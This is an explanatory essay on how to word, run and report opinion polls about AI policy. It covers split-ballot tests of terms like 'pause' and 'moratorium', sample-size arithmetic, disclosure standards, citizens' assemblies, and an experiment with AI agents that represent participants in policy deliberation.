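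AI models can help check a draft. In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT look for ambiguities in 262 survey questions. GPT-4 was 15 percentage points more likely than the older GPT-3.5 to warn that a question was leading. But 98% of the sets of comments included a warning about a vague term, partly because the researchers had defined that category too broadly, so a writer would learn little from that warning. They ran the test in late 2023, and current models are much more capable. Even so, the best way to learn what voters understand by "licensing" is to ask a few dozen of them to explain the question in their own words.

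### Rewriting "Do you support a pause on AI?"

This question leaves at least five things open:

- whether companies would stop training AI models, releasing them or letting people use them
- which models the pause would cover
- who would have to obey, and whether that includes companies in other countries
- when the pause would end
- what would happen without it

Someone who answers "yes" could want a six-month break in training or an indefinite end to chatbots. A more precise version, which can serve as version A of a split-ballot experiment, might be:

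> Suppose Congress were considering a law that would place a 12-month pause on training AI models that need more computing power than any existing model. The law would apply to companies in the United States but not in other countries. It would allow more time for safety research but could delay benefits such as new medicines. The alternative would be to let companies keep training these models under current rules, which could bring those benefits sooner but leave less time to find dangers. Would you prefer the new law or the alternative, or are you not sure?

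Each of the other versions changes one part of version A. Pollsters would assign every respondent to a single version at random.

| Version | Word | When it ends | Alternative | What a difference from version A would measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | After 12 months | Current rules | |
| B | Moratorium | After 12 months | Current rules | The effect of the word |
| C | Pause | When independent experts agree that such models are safe | Current rules | The effect of the end condition |
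| D | Pause | After 12 months | Models must pass government safety tests before release | The effect of the alternative |

Only version B tests a label. Version C describes a different policy and version D offers a different choice, so people could reasonably answer those versions differently. The share who answer "not sure" would help to explain any effect of the word "moratorium". If the word lowered support mainly by making more people unsure, they probably didn't know it, rather than disliked it.

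The number of respondents depends on how small an effect the pollster wants to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the true difference is as large as they specified, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. The number needed for each version is

$$
n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the levels of support under the two versions. The 1.96 is the same figure as in the margin of error, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Near 50% support, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. To detect a difference of 5 points, each version therefore needs 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 people. To detect 10 points, it needs about 390.

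The whole experiment would need about 6,300 people to detect 5-point effects, or 1,570 to detect 10-point effects. An ordinary poll of 1,000, split four ways, could reliably detect only differences of 12 or 13 points. These figures assume no weighting and allow a 5% risk of a false positive in each of the three comparisons with version A. Keeping the risk at 5% for all three together would raise the requirement for a 5-point effect to about 2,090 people per version, or 8,360 in total.

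A pollster could save money by using all eight combinations of the two words, two end conditions and two alternatives. Half of the respondents would see "pause" and half "moratorium", whatever else they read, so about 3,140 people in total would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of the word. That would be an average effect, however, and the word might matter more under one end condition than the other.

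### Reporting the answers

ESOMAR, an association for the research industry, says any published report of a poll should state at least the research company, the sponsor, the population studied, the sample size, the method of interview and the dates. The list omits the wording of the questions, although ESOMAR elsewhere asks pollsters to be transparent about it. When a poll uses a contested label, the wording may be the most important item to report.

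The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets stricter rules for its members. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires them to disclose the exact wording as soon as they release results, along with the sponsor, the original funder if different, and any earlier material that might have influenced the answers.

AAPOR gives the example of a survey for the tobacco industry, which shows why it matters what respondents hear before a question. The industry opposed Morales, the attorney general of Texas, who was considering suing it. Interviewers asked whether he deserved re-election, and 42% of respondents said yes. The interviewers then read out statements that highlighted and sometimes distorted his positions, and asked again. Publishing only the second result, without those statements, would have seriously misled readers.

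Pew Research Center publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with every survey report. The Journalist's Resource advises reporters to ask for the questions if a pollster doesn't publish them. It also passes on a suggestion that news outlets avoid covering research by organisations that don't follow open science practices. Requiring the questionnaire is a more practical rule, because strictly applying that suggestion could exclude most academic research on AI attitudes. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 17% of publications in their database provided raw data.

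Dreksler and colleagues advise readers to look at every answer, not only the one in the headline. In a British survey, the largest group of adults, 43%, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% thought the risks were greater and 14% thought the benefits were. Reporting only the last two figures would make it sound as if pessimists were a two-to-one majority. Readers should also check how the question defined its terms, whether it included arguments, and who paid for the survey, because a sponsor can choose which results to publish.

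The guide also warns against treating support for a policy as a prediction of how people will vote, or assuming that results from one country apply in another. Very small percentages are especially suspect. Dreksler and colleagues cite research showing that between 4% and 7% of respondents recruited through open online sign-ups give false answers, which tend to be positive, so a finding that 5% of people support an extreme policy may come entirely from false answers. They conclude that no single survey can settle what the public thinks about AI, and urge governments to fund surveys that repeat the same questions for years.

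Reporters can follow most of this advice without using much extra space. For example, they could write, "In a poll by a group that favours AI regulation, 63% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to required safeguards."

### Describing a policy

Officials and advocates who call for slower AI development should specify, as a question writer should, how much slower it should be, who would have to slow down and when they could speed up again. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but the verb "pace" doesn't specify any of these details.

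Both companies also made a more specific promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds couldn't reassure a rival company or government. A proposal to slow down therefore needs to specify who would check compliance and by what standard.

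Landemore and Tang compare the problem to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who expects someone else to leave will settle for a hare. Similarly, a company or country might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because it doesn't trust the others to slow down. Landemore and Tang want a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace.

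### Informing people before asking them

An ordinary poll measures people's opinions based on what they already know. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues that polls give only broad indicators of how the public judges rival proposals. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents before asking for their opinions, but they still answered alone. Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls choose a group at random, give its members evidence and have them discuss it. They often survey the group before and after to measure how opinions change.

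Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such event, held in October 2025. The lab brought together 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Because news during the event could also have changed opinions, it was important to have control groups, 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, who did not take part in the discussions. But the Colorado groups were so small that comparing their final answers would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Measuring how each person's answers changed would be more precise.

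These methods show what people might think if they learned more, which can differ greatly from what the public thinks now. A legislator who wants to know whether voters will accept a bill next month needs a poll, but one who is designing a licensing system may learn more from an assembly, whose members have time to ask what a licence would involve. Having that time should make labels less powerful, though the wording of the briefing could still influence members. Organisers could test this by randomly giving half of the discussion groups a briefing that uses the term "licensing" and the other half the same briefing with the term "safety approval".

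The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with AI companies on a November 2025 forum about AI agents, which had 503 participants in the United States and India. Companies that sponsor such a forum can contribute technical knowledge, but they also have a stake in how the briefing describes their products.

Most people never attend an assembly. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests using media coverage to spread the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions. But outside the assembly, those reasons become ordinary political messages. In the one large AI experiment with a follow-up, the messages had no detectable effect after two months.

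California instead invited every resident to join an online programme. The most popular themes, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), included holding AI companies accountable for harm and setting rules for safe use. Open participation can produce ideas that a pollster wouldn't think of, such as one resident's proposal to make companies "open up their black box". But people who volunteer may care much more about AI than other residents do, so the results can't show what most Californians want.

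### AI agents as representatives

AI could make discussions about policy cheaper. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. Each of 746 American participants tried three processes, in random order, for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy itself.

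Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single model. Anthis and colleagues' headline result is that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure matches a questionnaire given after each process, which is the most favourable measure. The same calculation gives 58% for the direct comparison and 40% for ratings during the discussions. People preferred agents to the single model on every measure.

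The experiment didn't compare agents with a citizens' assembly, because even the participants who spoke for themselves were talking to machines. When the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

In 5,947 discussions between AI agents representing simulated people, those people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct an agent could gain more influence than people who didn't. About 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation. The agents also used the labels given in the task. For example, one of the four privacy priorities was limits on government "surveillance", and the experiment didn't test whether calling it "monitoring" would have changed that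 priority's share of the budget.

When the researchers first asked agents to draft general policy statements, the simulated people accepted them so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. A fixed budget worked better because money for one priority was no longer available for another, which gave the simulated people a real alternative to consider.

AAPOR tells its members not to call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". The simulated discussions are evidence of how agents behave and don't measure public opinion. Agents that represent real people are a harder case, because a person gives the interview but the agent supplies the later arguments. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

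### When is a persuasive label fair?

Fixed definitions are most useful in laws and contracts, where somebody can enforce them. The European Commission's definition of "open source" affects which companies can claim a legal exemption, whereas the Open Source Initiative can't make Meta or the European Union use its definition. One argument for everyone using plain words with fixed definitions is that voters could then compare proposals and companies couldn't claim credit for something they haven't done. In a news story, "anyone can download the model, but the licence restricts some companies" is more informative than either side's label.

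Others argue that no neutral word exists, since every name emphasizes some features and leaves out others. In the debate over preemption of state AI laws, for example, "national standard" and "blocking states" each favour one side. Some names are still more accurate than others. "National standard" would have been a false description of the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, while "blocking states from enforcing AI laws" was accurate, if unflattering. If a bill both set a national standard and blocked states from enforcing their own laws, a pollster could give each description to a random half of respondents and publish both results.

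A third view is that advocates may use whichever accurate words work best. Audiences expect advocates to persuade, opponents can answer, and a campaign that uses only bland language may lose to one that doesn't. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026) provides a test, reporting that 78% of likely Colorado voters supported banning companies from using "surveillance data", such as browsing history and location, to set individual prices or wages. Nearly three quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice, so many of them probably based their opinion on the description.

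"Surveillance" reasonably describes tracking where people go, but the ban also covered "other personal information", which might include a shop's record of what a customer usually buys. Some voters who dislike tracking may like the discounts these records make possible. A campaigner can fairly use the label in a speech if the full terms are easy to find. In a poll, though, the label makes it harder to tell whether people support the ban or just dislike the word "surveillance". The sponsors could have checked by asking half of the respondents about "personal data" instead.

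A label misleads when it makes people expect something the policy doesn't contain, or hides something they would object to. Advocates can test for this by showing one random group the label alone and another the label with the policy's full terms. If support is much lower in the second group, the label was probably attracting people who didn't want the policy.

Pollsters have a stricter duty than advocates because they claim to measure opinion. AAPOR (2022) tells researchers not to use surveys for campaigning or to produce predetermined results. The AI Policy Institute says its role is to "both gauge and shape public opinion". A group can do both honestly if it measures opinion fairly and then argues from the result, but it has a reason to prefer questions that produce the answers it wants. One remedy is to write the questions with an opponent, as the institute did with Dean Ball for its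 September 2024 poll on SB 1047. Support was 62% and opposition 25%, compared with 65% and 25% in an earlier poll that the institute had worded without him.
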